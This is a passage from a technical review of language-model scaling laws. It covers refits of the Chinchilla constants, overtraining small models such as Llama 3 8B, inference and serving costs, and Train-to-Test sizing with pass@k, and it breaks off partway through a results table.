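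In a deliberately harsh test with noisy data, the largest error in the exponent for size was 716% with the parabola method, 44% with the direct fit used in the Chinchilla paper and 34% with variable projection. The test combined very unequal exponents with drifting samples, and its noise ranged from the highest level seen in real experiments to four times that level. Under ideal conditions, with equal exponents, centred samples and realistic noise, the parabola method had no bias, but its estimates still had about eight times the variance of those from the other two methods.

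### The Chinchilla data, fitted again

Hoffmann and colleagues' fit had the same problem with early stopping. Besiroglu and colleagues discovered this by reconstructing about 245 of the Chinchilla runs from a scatter chart in Hoffmann's paper, where each dot's position gives a model's size and compute and its colour gives the loss. The loss can only be read from the colour scale to within about 0.01, but the published formula still clearly didn't fit the runs. Besiroglu's new formula was closer for 90% of them.

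Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 caused most of the visible misfit, because it inflates the penalty for limited data by about 13% for a typical run of 100 billion tokens. The unrounded constants fit much better, but still significantly worse than the new ones. The original team later confirmed that the remaining misfit came from averaging the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the values so small that the optimizer stopped too soon.

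The same fault explains some implausibly narrow confidence intervals. Hoffmann and colleagues gave the exponent for size as between 0.454 and 0.455. They estimated this uncertainty by refitting the formula to random resamples of the runs, but each refit also stopped early, so the constants hardly moved from their starting values. Besiroglu and colleagues found an 80% interval about 50 times as wide, and estimated that the published precision would have required some 600,000 training runs.

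| Constant | Original, unrounded | Refitted | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

B has changed fivefold, and its standard error is more than half its value. This matters less than it seems to, because the effects of a larger B and a larger β nearly cancel over the range of the data, though not outside it.

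### Both sets of constants at 10²⁶ FLOP

The closed-form optimum from the previous section shows how much the choice of constants matters for a large model. At 10²⁶ FLOP, C/6 is 1.667 × 10²⁵.

- With the original constants, (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) is 1.300 and (C/6)^0.4565 is 3.26 × 10¹¹. Their product is 424 billion parameters.
- With the refitted constants the two factors are 0.1196 and 8.49 × 10¹², which gives 1.02 trillion parameters.

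The table adds two cases. One uses the constants as printed in the Chinchilla paper. The other uses constants that Czech and colleagues published as a check of their software. Those constants come from a squared-error fit to 217 Chinchilla runs below 10²¹ FLOP.

| Constants | Best size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rounded | 330 billion | 50 trillion | 153 |
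| Original, unrounded | 424 billion | 39 trillion | 93 |
| Refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.02 trillion | 16 trillion | 16 |
| Squared-error fit by Czech and colleagues | 2.3 trillion | 7 trillion | 3 |

All four rows use data from the same experiment. At 10²¹ FLOP, near the top of the experimental range, the last three sets of constants give 2.2, 2.8 and 3.4 billion parameters, and a developer could use any of them. The largest of these three answers is 1.5 times the smallest at that point, but more than five times the smallest when compute is 100,000 times greater.

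*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* supports the rule of 20 tokens per parameter after examining a different kind of error, in the reported model sizes. The sizes that Hoffmann and colleagues report differ by up to 15.2% from those that a standard formula gives for the same architectures. The best ratio stayed near 20 whichever sizes the researchers used. When they deliberately multiplied every size by the same constant, the ratio changed but its trend did not. When they added a constant instead, the ratio no longer stayed level as compute grew, because the addition changes small models proportionally more than large ones. As the constant went from minus 40 million to plus 40 million parameters, α rose from 0.20 to 0.48.

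This is reassuring about the ratio near the budgets Hoffmann and colleagues tested. It is weaker evidence about the table above, because all these fits used the refitting code from Besiroglu and colleagues and therefore the same method.

### Different text, different skills

Even a perfect fit would describe only one mixture of text and one training recipe. Li and colleagues warn in their survey that the choice of equation, training set-up or optimization method can change the conclusion.

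DeepSeek's experiments show that the best model size depends on the training text. In Czech and colleagues' list of published exponents, DeepSeek's exponent for size is 0.450 on an early version of the company's data and 0.524 on a later one. Over a 100,000-fold increase in compute, that difference more than doubles the best size. Besiroglu and colleagues summarise DeepSeek as finding that higher-quality text favours fewer tokens per parameter.

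The best size also depends on what the developer wants the model to do. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, drew separate IsoFLOP curves for answering factual questions and for writing code, using 19 sets of test questions and nine budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. They compared the lowest point of each curve with Meta's curve for Llama 3. The best models for factual questions were larger and trained on less text, while the best models for code were smaller and trained on more.

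That could have been a side effect of the training mixture, which was 58% factual documents and 20% code. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied both shares widely at the smallest budget. Increasing the share of either kind of text raised the best model size for the matching skill, but at equal shares the best size was still larger for factual questions than for code. Their explanation is that facts are harder to compress than code, so memorising them takes more parameters. The two skills had the same best size only when the mixture held about 2.1 times as much code as factual text.

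A developer who measures loss on the wrong validation text will therefore choose the wrong model size. At the smallest budget, the best size differed between validation sets by more than 30% for the standard training mixture and by almost 50% for some other mixtures. At the three largest budgets, the difference was smaller but still above 10%. Meta trained Llama 3 on roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. A company building a coding model with the same compute would have reason to choose a smaller model, although Roberts and colleagues varied the mixture only at 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Meta's budget was millions of times larger.

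### Learning rates and the shape of the formula

Porian and colleagues had already shown that poorly matched batch sizes and learning rates can change the exponent. In Meta's small runs, every model at a given budget had the same batch size, and warmup always lasted 2,000 steps. At the smallest batch size of 250,000 tokens, warmup took 500 million tokens, which is more than a tenth of the best run at 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and a larger share of the runs with bigger models at that budget. *Skaling* avoids this problem by setting the learning rate and batch size with a formula based on the model's size and number of training tokens.

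Even with well-tuned runs, the three-term formula may have the wrong shape. It assumes that extra text reduces the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 models, at a cost of some 3 million H100 hours, and found that the benefit of extra text depends on the model's size. Their replacement, called Farseer, is

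L(N, D) = e^(a₃N^γ + b₃) + e^(a₂N^β + b₂) × D^(−e^(a₁N^α + b₁))

The first term is the loss that would remain with unlimited text. The rest is a power law in D whose coefficient and exponent both change with N. With the published constants, the exponent on D falls from about 0.46 for a model with 100 million parameters to 0.19 for one with 10 billion, so more text can still lower the larger model's loss substantially after it has nearly stopped helping the smaller one.

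Farseer's average error in predicting larger and off-grid runs was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the three-term formula. Its error was 0.47% for a model with 25.1 billion parameters, about four times the largest in the main grid. Under this law, the best number of tokens per parameter rises steadily with compute and is 20 only at about 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP. Li, Zheng and colleagues note that recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 follow the same trend. This is weak support for the law, because developers often deliberately train on more tokens than is compute-optimal.

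Farseer did less well in later tests. *Skaling* compares it with the three-term formula and with its own outer-exponent law on two grids of training runs, one of them Farseer's. On the full grids, Farseer predicted the loss less accurately than the three-term formula in six of eight comparisons. *Skaling* fitted every law with the same optimizer, while Farseer's creators had used their own stepwise procedure, so Farseer's advantage may depend partly on the fitting method. When the fit used only the runs that used less compute, Farseer beat the three-term formula in all eight comparisons.

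The *Skaling* law had the lowest error in all of these tests, and it also supports the idea that size and data interact. On the researchers' own grid, its error for runs well beyond the fitted range was 0.70%, against 5.17% for the three-term formula. The two laws differ far more in the split they recommend, with best ratios of tokens to parameters 100-fold apart at frontier budgets and model sizes tenfold apart.

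### How much a wrong size costs

The usual reply is that none of this matters much, since the loss curve is flat near its minimum. The three-term formula gives a way to check. At the optimum αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, so the penalty for size makes up a share β/(α+β) of the loss above the floor and the penalty for data makes up the rest. If a developer chooses k times the best size and keeps compute fixed, the loss above the floor is multiplied by

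[β × k^(−α) + α × k^β] / (α+β)

With the refitted constants, this is 1.031 for both k = 2 and k = ½, so a model that is twice or half the optimal size has about 3% more avoidable loss.

With the best model size for each compute budget C, the loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.178), where 0.178 is αβ/(α+β). A ratio of 1.031 in that loss therefore corresponds to a ratio of 1.031^(1/0.178) ≈ 1.19 in compute, so a model of the right size would have reached the same loss with about 84% of the compute.

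| Size too large or too small by a factor of | Rise in loss at 10²¹ FLOP | Rise in loss at 10²⁶ FLOP | Share of compute wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 16% |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.008 | 48% |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 82% |

Meta was right that the curves flatten as compute grows. The same twofold error raises the loss by 0.015 at 10²¹ FLOP and by 0.002 at 10²⁶. But they flatten because all the avoidable loss is shrinking, and the last column is 16% at every budget. At 10²⁶ FLOP, that is 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 25 times Chinchilla's entire compute budget.

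If a model's size is off by a factor of k, the share of compute wasted is roughly ½(α+β) × (ln k)² for modest errors. Being 25% off wastes almost no compute, so the difference between 402 billion and 405 billion parameters is negligible. If the refitted constants are right, a developer who followed the original ones at 10²⁶ FLOP would waste 23% of the compute, although the loss would be only 0.003 above the best achievable. A tenfold error, the size of the gap between *Skaling* and the three-term formula at the frontier, would waste more than four fifths of the compute.

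The curve's flatness also makes its minimum hard to find. In the real experiments that Czech and colleagues examined, losses typically scattered around the fitted curve by 0.01 to 0.05. A twofold error in model size at 10²¹ FLOP changes the loss by only 0.015, so noise can easily hide it. This matters little to a developer who cares only about the final loss, but it makes the next model's size hard to predict, because a wide range of sizes fits the evidence almost equally well.

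Choosing the wrong model size may affect test scores more than it affects loss. Accuracy usually follows an S-shaped curve as loss falls, and Roberts and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that large models may be on the steep part of that curve, where a small difference in loss produces a visible difference in accuracy. The calculation also covers only training. A model twice the optimal size reaches almost the same loss as one half the optimal size, but needs four times as much compute for every token its users read or write.

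## Llama 3 8B: training a small model longer because it will be used more

Llama 3 8B, the smallest model in Meta's 2024 release, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. By the 6ND rule, its training took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fifth more than for the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, the compute-optimal model for that budget has 81 billion parameters, about ten times as many as Llama 3 8B, and 1.5 trillion training tokens.

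Meta deliberately trained the model on more text than the compute-optimal amount, which its announcement put at about 200 billion tokens for 8 billion parameters (Meta, 2024). Meta acknowledged that a larger model can match the small one with less training compute, but preferred the small one because it is much cheaper to run.

The loss formula gives a rough estimate of how much use justifies the longer training. With 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the predicted loss is 0.205 above the floor. A compute-optimal model reaches the same loss with 34 billion parameters and 640 billion tokens. Training it takes 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a fifth of what Meta used, but it then needs 6.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for each token in use, compared with 1.6 × 10¹⁰ for the 8B model. The 8B model therefore uses less compute for training and use combined once it has processed about 11 trillion tokens, which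 takes three years at 10 billion tokens a day and less than four months at 100 billion.

*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) mentions customer adoption and the memory limits of the chips that will run the model as reasons, besides compute, to choose a small one. It also notes that a developer can often extend a compute budget by training for longer. Meta released Llama 3 8B openly, so other people who run it got much of the saving in compute.

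### Minimising the cost of training plus use

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, first presented in 2023, turned the Chinchilla problem around. Instead of fixing the compute, they fixed a target loss, ℓ, and looked for the cheapest way to train and run a model that reaches it:

minimise 6ND + 2N·D_inf, subject to E + A/N^α + B/D^β = ℓ

Here D_inf is the number of tokens, input and output together, that the model processes in use over its lifetime.

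The condition for the best size follows from a small change. Make the model 1% smaller, and the total cost falls by 1%, because both terms are proportional to N. To get back to the target loss, the developer must add text, and the percentage needed is αA/N^α divided by βB/D^β. Each extra 1% of text raises the total cost by only 1/(1 + D_inf/3D) percent, because it makes training more expensive and leaves the cost of use alone. At the best size the saving and the extra cost cancel:

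αA/N^α = βB/D^β × (1 + D_inf/3D)

If nobody uses the model, D_inf is zero and this is the Chinchilla condition. When use takes as much compute as training, at D_inf = 3D, the bracket equals 2, so the developer should keep shrinking the model until a 1% change in its size affects the loss twice as much as a 1% change in the amount of training text. For a given D_inf and target loss, the condition becomes one equation for D, which has no general algebraic solution and which Sardana's team solved numerically.

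The table applies the condition to Llama 3 8B's predicted loss, using the refitted constants. The last column compares the total with the cost of serving the same demand from the 34-billion-parameter model.

| Tokens in use | Best size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Total compute (FLOP) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 billion | 0.64 trillion | 19 | 1.3 × 10²³ | – |
| 1 trillion | 23 billion | 0.99 trillion | 43 | 1.8 × 10²³ | 7% |
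| 100 trillion | 8.7 billion | 9.9 trillion | 1,140 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 67% |

Meta's choice is the best one if demand is about 190 trillion tokens. At 100 trillion tokens it costs 2% more than the best model, but at 1 trillion it costs four times as much.

Sardana and colleagues used constants close to the original Chinchilla ones and assumed lower demand, so their examples are less extreme. In one, a developer who wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter compute-optimal model and expects 10 trillion tokens of use should train a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28% of the compute.

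The method assumes that models of equal quality attract equal demand, although a smaller one responds faster and may attract more. It also requires a forecast of lifetime demand before training starts, which Bian, Yan and Venkataraman consider impractical (*Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, 2025). Going by the table, a developer who prepares for 100 trillion tokens and gets 1 trillion uses 2.9 times the necessary compute, and one who makes the opposite mistake uses 2.1 times. These forecasts are off by a factor of 100, so even a crude estimate is useful. The estimate should allow for how people will use the model, since making many attempts at each question multiplies D_inf.

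### Loss at thousands of tokens per parameter

Nearly all of the Chinchilla runs had fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter, so applying the formula at 1,900 is a long extrapolation. Sardana's team tested it with 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters, without repeating any text. Loss kept falling throughout the range they tested, and so did errors on a broad collection of language, knowledge and reasoning tests. But they trained only the smallest model to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The next size up stopped at 1,000, the 2.5-billion-parameter model at 500, and the largest had a single run at 20.

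These results count against Harm de Vries's suggestion that a model smaller than about 30% of the compute-optimal size can't reach the same loss, however much text it is trained on. The formula still implies some limit, because more text doesn't reduce its penalty for small size. With the refitted constants, the limit is about 15% of the compute-optimal number of parameters, or 5 billion in the Llama example. At 24%, Llama 3 8B is above that limit but close enough that each further reduction in size would need a great deal more text.

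The experiments also showed that extra text helps less than the usual fits predict. When Sardana's team fitted the formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated the gains from much longer training. Adding the longer runs changed α from 0.08 to 0.18, β from 0.13 to 0.24 and the floor from 0.17 to 1.45. No version fitted the long runs of the 150-million-parameter model well. The constants are uncertain because there were so few runs, but if Llama 3 8B's true loss is higher than the formula predicts, the compute-optimal model that matches it has fewer than 34 billion parameters, and the extra training saves compute overall only after more than 11 trillion tokens of use.

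Meta's evidence supports training small models longer, but it is limited. Meta reports that the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models both kept improving log-linearly up to 15 trillion tokens, meaning by a similar amount each time the training text grew by the same factor. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* adds that the smaller models do better than compute-optimal ones with the same inference budget. Meta also used the 405-billion-parameter flagship model to improve the smaller models after their main training, so the finished models' scores don't isolate the benefit of more text.

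### Fine-tuning an overtrained model

After this long first stage, called pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model before releasing it. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples, such as instructions with good responses. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pretraining can make the fine-tuned model worse.

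One study fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, saved at different points in one training run. It used the same instruction data for every version and chose the best learning rate for each. Before fine-tuning, versions trained on more text always did better. After fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, and 2% worse on school science questions. It performed about as well as a version trained on half as much text.

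They attribute this to the parameters becoming more sensitive to change during long training. They added random noise of a fixed strength to the parameters of small models and found that the damage grew with the amount of pretraining. At first the model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so more text still helps. Past some point the sensitivity outweighs the improvement. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. A lower learning rate reduces the damage, but it can also stop the model from learning the new task properly.

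The drop did not appear in OLMo-7B with up to 3 trillion tokens, only about 430 per parameter. In OLMo-1B, it began at around 2,500 tokens per parameter. If the threshold depends on tokens per parameter, Llama 3 8B is just below it, but two model sizes and a few fine-tuning datasets are not enough to establish this dependence.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes much of the effect to the decay of the learning rate near the end of pretraining, so the amount of text may not be the main cause. In SmolLM3, an open 3-billion-parameter model whose learning rate was constant for most of the run, sensitivity to noise stayed flat until the decay began and then rose sharply. The damage from fine-tuning jumped at the same time. This evidence is correlational and comes mostly from models of 1 to 3 billion parameters.

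It is unclear whether the extra text or the learning-rate decay makes the models more sensitive. Springer and colleagues also trained small models from scratch and let the learning rate fall to zero in every one. The models trained on more text were still more sensitive, but they had also spent more steps at low learning rates. If decay is the cause, the problem is easier to fix. Rofin and colleagues recommend a shorter decay in pretraining and the smallest fine-tuning learning rate at which the model still learns the task, and a developer can do both without giving up the small model. The losses that Springer and colleagues measured are also modest compared with a possible saving of two thirds of the lifetime compute.

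### What it costs to serve a token

The 2N rule leaves out the time a chip spends waiting for memory, which is most of the time when it generates text for only a few users. Nvidia's A100, the chip in the cost estimates by Sardana and colleagues, can do 312 trillion operations per second but read only about 1.6 trillion bytes per second. To produce one token for one user, it must read every parameter, typically at two bytes each, and do two operations with it. At one operation per byte, the chip runs at about 0.5% of its peak speed. It would need to process about 200 requests at once to keep its arithmetic units busy.

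Large batches run into a second problem. For every earlier token in a text, attention needs two lists of numbers, called the key and the value. The chip stores these in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache takes

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

for every token of text. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers and 8 key-value heads with 128 numbers each, so at two bytes per number the cache takes about 115 kilobytes per token. A request with 4,096 input and 1,024 output tokens ends with nearly 600 megabytes. The parameters take about 6 gigabytes, so around eleven such requests have caches as large as the whole model. Requests can't normally share these caches, and the chip must read each one again for every new token. With long texts, the cost of use therefore depends on the length of the text and the design of the attention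 layers as well as on N.

An input token costs much less than an output token. The chip can process all the tokens of a prompt in one pass, which uses its arithmetic units about as efficiently as training does, but it has to produce the tokens of a reply one after another, which uses them less efficiently.

Sardana's team therefore repeated their calculation in dollars. They assumed that training and processing input run at 50% of the chip's peak and generating output at 1%, and that an average chat request has 70 input and 215 output tokens. For a model that matches the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and handles 5 trillion tokens in use, minimising FLOP gives 16.4 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion training tokens and a 16% saving in compute, while minimising dollars gives 8.6 billion parameters, 12.1 trillion training tokens and a 58% saving in cost. The average token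 in use costs more than ten times as much, relative to a training token, as the 2N and 6N rules imply, so spending on use overtakes spending on training when D_inf is about a quarter of D.

The result depends heavily on the 1% figure. A busy service with large batches uses its chips at far more than 1% of their capacity, so its best model is between the two answers. The number of tokens in a given text also matters. Meta reports that Llama 3 8B runs about as efficiently as Llama 2 7B despite having a billion more parameters, partly because its new tokenizer splits the same text into up to 15% fewer tokens.

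### Same size, different shape

Two models with the same number of parameters can also differ in speed. Bian and colleagues found that latency, the time a user waits for a response, differed by up to 3.5 times between such models. MiniCPM-1B was slower than Qwen2.5-14B, which has more than ten times as many parameters. The main reason is the number of layers. A chip can do much of the work within a layer in parallel, but it has to work through the layers in order, so latency grows in proportion to their number.

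They therefore added the model's shape to the three-term formula:

L = (E + A/N^α + B/D^β) × (1 + εR^γ)

R is the model's width divided by its number of layers, and ε and γ are fitted constants. A developer sets limits on size, training text and latency, then looks for the lowest predicted loss within them. The developer doesn't have to forecast lifetime demand, but has to choose the size limit on some other basis, usually the device's memory. The researchers fitted the law to models of 80 to 339 million parameters and used it to design Morph-1B, which responded 1.8 times as fast as comparable open models with similar accuracy. They measured speed with one request at a time, which favours wide, shallow models.

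Earlier work suggests that models with fewer layers generalise worse after fine-tuning, so Bian, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture*, kept the number of layers fixed at each model size. They varied the model's width, the split of parameters between attention and the MLP (the other large block in each layer), and the number of attention heads that share one set of keys and values. They trained more than 200 models with 80 million to 3 billion parameters on 8 to 100 billion tokens.

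Loss followed a U-shaped curve in both the width and the division of parameters, so each has a best value. Sharing keys and values affected loss irregularly, so the researchers had to search for a good setting by trial and error. Their law multiplies the best loss for a given N and D by two corrections, one for width and one for the division of parameters.

They then trained new designs and compared them with the Llama 3.2 designs, trained on the same 100 billion tokens:

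| Design | Aim | Average accuracy | Llama 3.2 design of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda-1B | Lowest loss | 57.0% | 54.9% |
| Surefire-1B | Speed at equal loss | 55.4% | 54.9% |
| Panda-3B | Lowest loss | 62.5% | 61.9% |
| Surefire-3B | Speed at equal loss | 62.6% | 61.9% |

The Surefire models produced up to 42% more tokens per second, but the largest gain in accuracy, 2.1 points, came from a different model, Panda-1B. The best shape also changed with model size. A law fitted only to 1-billion-parameter models predicted the 3-billion-parameter results better than one that also included much smaller models, so these shapes may not suit a model of 8 billion parameters or more. The tests covered only dense models before fine-tuning.

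If serving cost is proportional to size, a 42% speed-up saves about as much as cutting the parameters by 30%. A developer who improves the model's shape first therefore has less reason to shrink the model and overtrain it.

### Choosing a size to maximise profit

All these methods take the target quality or the demand as given. In practice a developer chooses how good a model to build and how much to charge for it, and a better model attracts more use. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, model this choice for a company with no competitors. The company chooses its model's size N, its training tokens D and the number of tokens t that it sells, to maximise

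profit = t × [ωf(q) − δt] − (6ND + 2Nt)/H

The square bracket is the price per token. It rises with the model's quality q and falls as the company sells more, and ω and δ set the strength of these two effects. H is the number of FLOP per dollar. The function f describes how much more customers will pay for better quality, assuming each customer buys only if the model is good enough for their needs. The constant γ sets how quickly the value of extra quality diminishes. At γ = 0 the price grows with the logarithm of quality, and at γ = −1 it grows in proportion to quality.

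For quality, Hao and Merrill replace the three-term formula with

q = min(aN^α, bD^β)

so that whichever of size and data is scarcer determines the result. Any surplus of the other is wasted money, and the company always sets aN^α equal to bD^β. They take α and β to be equal, as they nearly are in the Chinchilla fits, which makes the best number of tokens a fixed multiple of the number of parameters.

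With plenty of data and γ = 0, the best size and number of training tokens each grow at most in proportion to H. If a dollar buys twice as much computation, both can double, which takes four times the compute and twice the money. With γ = −1 and α = 0.3, the limits are higher, at about H^1.43 each for size and tokens and H^1.86 for spending. If the company has already used all its data, the best size depends only on the amount of data and how efficiently the model uses parameters and text, so cheaper chips reduce the training bill but don't make a larger model worthwhile.

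Under the simplified quality formula, tokens per parameter stay the same whether the company sells a million tokens or a quadrillion, so the theory can't account for Meta's overtraining. Hao and Merrill defend the simplification by arguing that size and data mostly complement each other in the Chinchilla law, which is true near the compute-optimal point. But overtraining works because a developer can still substitute some data for size. If the three-term formula replaced theirs, the company would still want the cheapest way to reach its chosen quality and sales. This is the problem Sardana's team solved, with t in place of D_inf. The theory would then predict overtraining and also supply the demand forecast that the earlier method lacks.

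Hao and Merrill find that, at γ = 0, profitable training spending can grow by a factor of at most 4.1 a year. They conclude that the industry's actual growth, a factor of 5 a year, is too fast, but that figure measures computation, while their limit is in dollars. They estimate that computation per dollar improves by a factor of 1.37 a year, so spending grows by a factor of about 3.6, which is within the limit.

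The theory has other weaknesses. It assumes a shape for demand without market data to support it, and it assumes that training data is free and that there are no competitors to push prices down. It also uses the same cost of 2N per token, which understates serving costs. The effect of better data efficiency is unclear, because it makes the best model smaller according to the introduction but larger according to the theorems.

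## Train-to-Test scaling: model size when each question gets many attempts

Sardana and colleagues treat the extra tokens a model processes in use only as a cost. But when a model tries the same question many times, the extra tokens also raise the chance of a correct answer. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. A small model can make more attempts for the same money, which gives developers another reason to build one.

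Nicholas Roberts, who also led the work on factual and coding skills described earlier, and nine co-workers turned this idea into a sizing rule in April 2026. They call it Train-to-Test scaling, and Roberts explained it in a talk that appears in Snorkel AI's *Train-to-Test (T²) Scaling Laws* (2026). The developer chooses the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the number of attempts k within two separate budgets:

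6ND ≤ C_train and 2Nk ≤ C_inf

C_inf is the compute available for each token of the answer, summed over all attempts. With 140 billion FLOP per token, a developer can run one attempt with a 70-billion-parameter model or ten with a 7-billion-parameter model. For the same training compute, the smaller model also trains on ten times as much text.

### Earlier trades between size and attempts

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per question from existing models. Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of a set of mathematics problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. At equal inference compute, Llama 3 8B solved more problems than Llama 3 70B on two sets of mathematics questions and one of formal proofs, but the 70B model almost always solved more programming contest problems. The Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters,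 solved none of the contest problems even with 10,000 attempts.

That comparison ignores the cost of training. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) includes it, and compares a small model that searches or revises its answers with a model about 14 times as large that answers once. If the large model has M times as many parameters and both train on the same text, equal total compute lets the small one use

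M + 3(M−1)/R

times as much inference compute, where R is the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number of training tokens. For M = 14 this is about 258 times at R = 0.16, but only 16 times at R = 22, because heavy use spreads the saving in training over many more answers. The small model generally won on easy and medium questions or under light use, and the large one on hard questions or under heavy use. Sardana and colleagues found that heavy use favours small models, but they put the saved compute into longer training. Roberts's team does the same.

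*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, roughly estimates that cutting training compute tenfold takes about 25 times as much inference compute. Amer, Dialameh and colleagues (2026), in *FLOP-Efficient Training*, propose stopping training early with test-time compute in mind, so that developers can release models sooner. Train-to-Test scaling instead addresses how to divide a fixed training budget.

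### Attempts as a fourth term

The first of the team's two models of performance adds a term to the Chinchilla formula:

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

G and γ are further fitted constants. The loss is now minus the logarithm of the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, averaged over questions. Spending the whole inference budget means k = C_inf/2N, so the new term becomes

G × (2N/C_inf)^γ

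This grows with N, because a larger model can afford fewer attempts. Setting the slope to zero as before, with D = C_train/6N, gives the condition for the best size:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β + γG/k^γ

This condition differs from the Chinchilla condition only in its last term. Because of that term, the developer should make the model smaller than the Chinchilla optimum and use the saved compute to train it on more text.

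The condition also shows why the recommended overtraining can become extreme. Suppose that the training budget keeps growing and C_inf stays fixed. The penalty for limited data fades away, and the best size approaches a ceiling:

N_max = (αA/γG)^(1/(α+γ)) × (C_inf/2)^(γ/(α+γ))

Near that ceiling, almost all additional training compute goes into training on more text, so tokens per parameter grow nearly in proportion to compute. If the inference budget also grows, the ceiling rises and the recommended tokens per parameter grow more slowly. A forecast for large training runs therefore depends heavily on how much compute the developer expects to use for each answer.

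The added term makes extra attempts reduce the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size and training. Even with unlimited attempts, the predicted loss never falls below E + A/N^α + B/D^β, whereas the true value should go to zero if the model has some chance on every question. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that extra attempts at coding problems helped more, on a logarithmic scale, when a model had more training compute. Its formula therefore includes a product of log C and log k, which the Train-to-Test formula lacks.

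It is unclear whether this makes the recommended size too large or too small. The rule compares models with equal training compute, so the answer depends on whether more parameters or more text causes the steeper gains, and Krajewski and colleagues don't separate the two. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) shows mathematically that the gain from attempts steepens with more training examples, up to a limit set by the difficulty of the questions. Levi advises training until the gain stops steepening and then spending compute on attempts. However, the result is for linear regression on fixed features, which is a very different problem from choosing the size of a language model.

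### Questions of unequal difficulty

The team's second model predicts pass@k directly. If a model solves a question with probability p on each attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability

1 − (1−p)^k

Using the model's average accuracy as p in this formula gives too high an answer whenever questions differ in difficulty, because many of the extra attempts go to questions the model would have solved anyway or has almost no chance of solving. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama 3 8B solves a mathematics problem 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them with ten attempts each. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

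Roberts's team therefore treats p as varying between questions according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. It has two constants, a and b, and its average is a/(a+b). When both are small, most questions are either very easy or nearly impossible. Averaging over the distribution gives

pass@k = 1 − [b/(a+b)] × [(b+1)/(a+b+1)] × … × [(b+k−1)/(a+b+k−1)]

With a = 0.324 and b = 0.876, the average is 27% and pass@10 is 61%, matching Iyengar's figures. The same constants predict 81% at 100 attempts and 96% at 10,000. Brown and colleagues measured 82.9% and 98.4% for this model on these problems, so a curve fitted to two numbers at ten attempts or fewer is still accurate to within three percentage points at 10,000 attempts.

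For large k, the failure rate under this distribution falls as a power law, k^(−a). *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) also finds in real models that failure on any single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, while the average failure rate over problems follows a power law because so many problems have a tiny chance of being solved. In the Train-to-Test version, the average and spread of p both depend on the model, so extra attempts can help some models more than others.

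### 106 small models

To fit and test the two models, the team used 106 checkpoints with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Porian and colleagues' experiments provided 85 of them. The team trained the other 21 itself, using far more tokens per parameter, because the first fits put the optimum outside the existing range. The eight tasks were four public tests and four sets of 1,000 simple questions written by other language models. The team calculated p from the probability a model assigned to the correct answer, so it didn't need to generate or check any attempts.

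When fitted only to the 85 older checkpoints, the four-term formula had a relative error of 2.8% in predicting the overtrained ones, and the Beta model had an error of 8.4%. Both were somewhat too optimistic. The team then compared the best overtrained model with the Chinchilla-optimal one, using a budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for training and 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token for inference. The number of attempts in the table, k, comes from setting 2Nk equal to the inference budget.

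| Task | Overtrained model | pass@k | Chinchilla-optimal model | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 37 million, 27 attempts | 49.9% | 455 million, 2 attempts | 27.3% |
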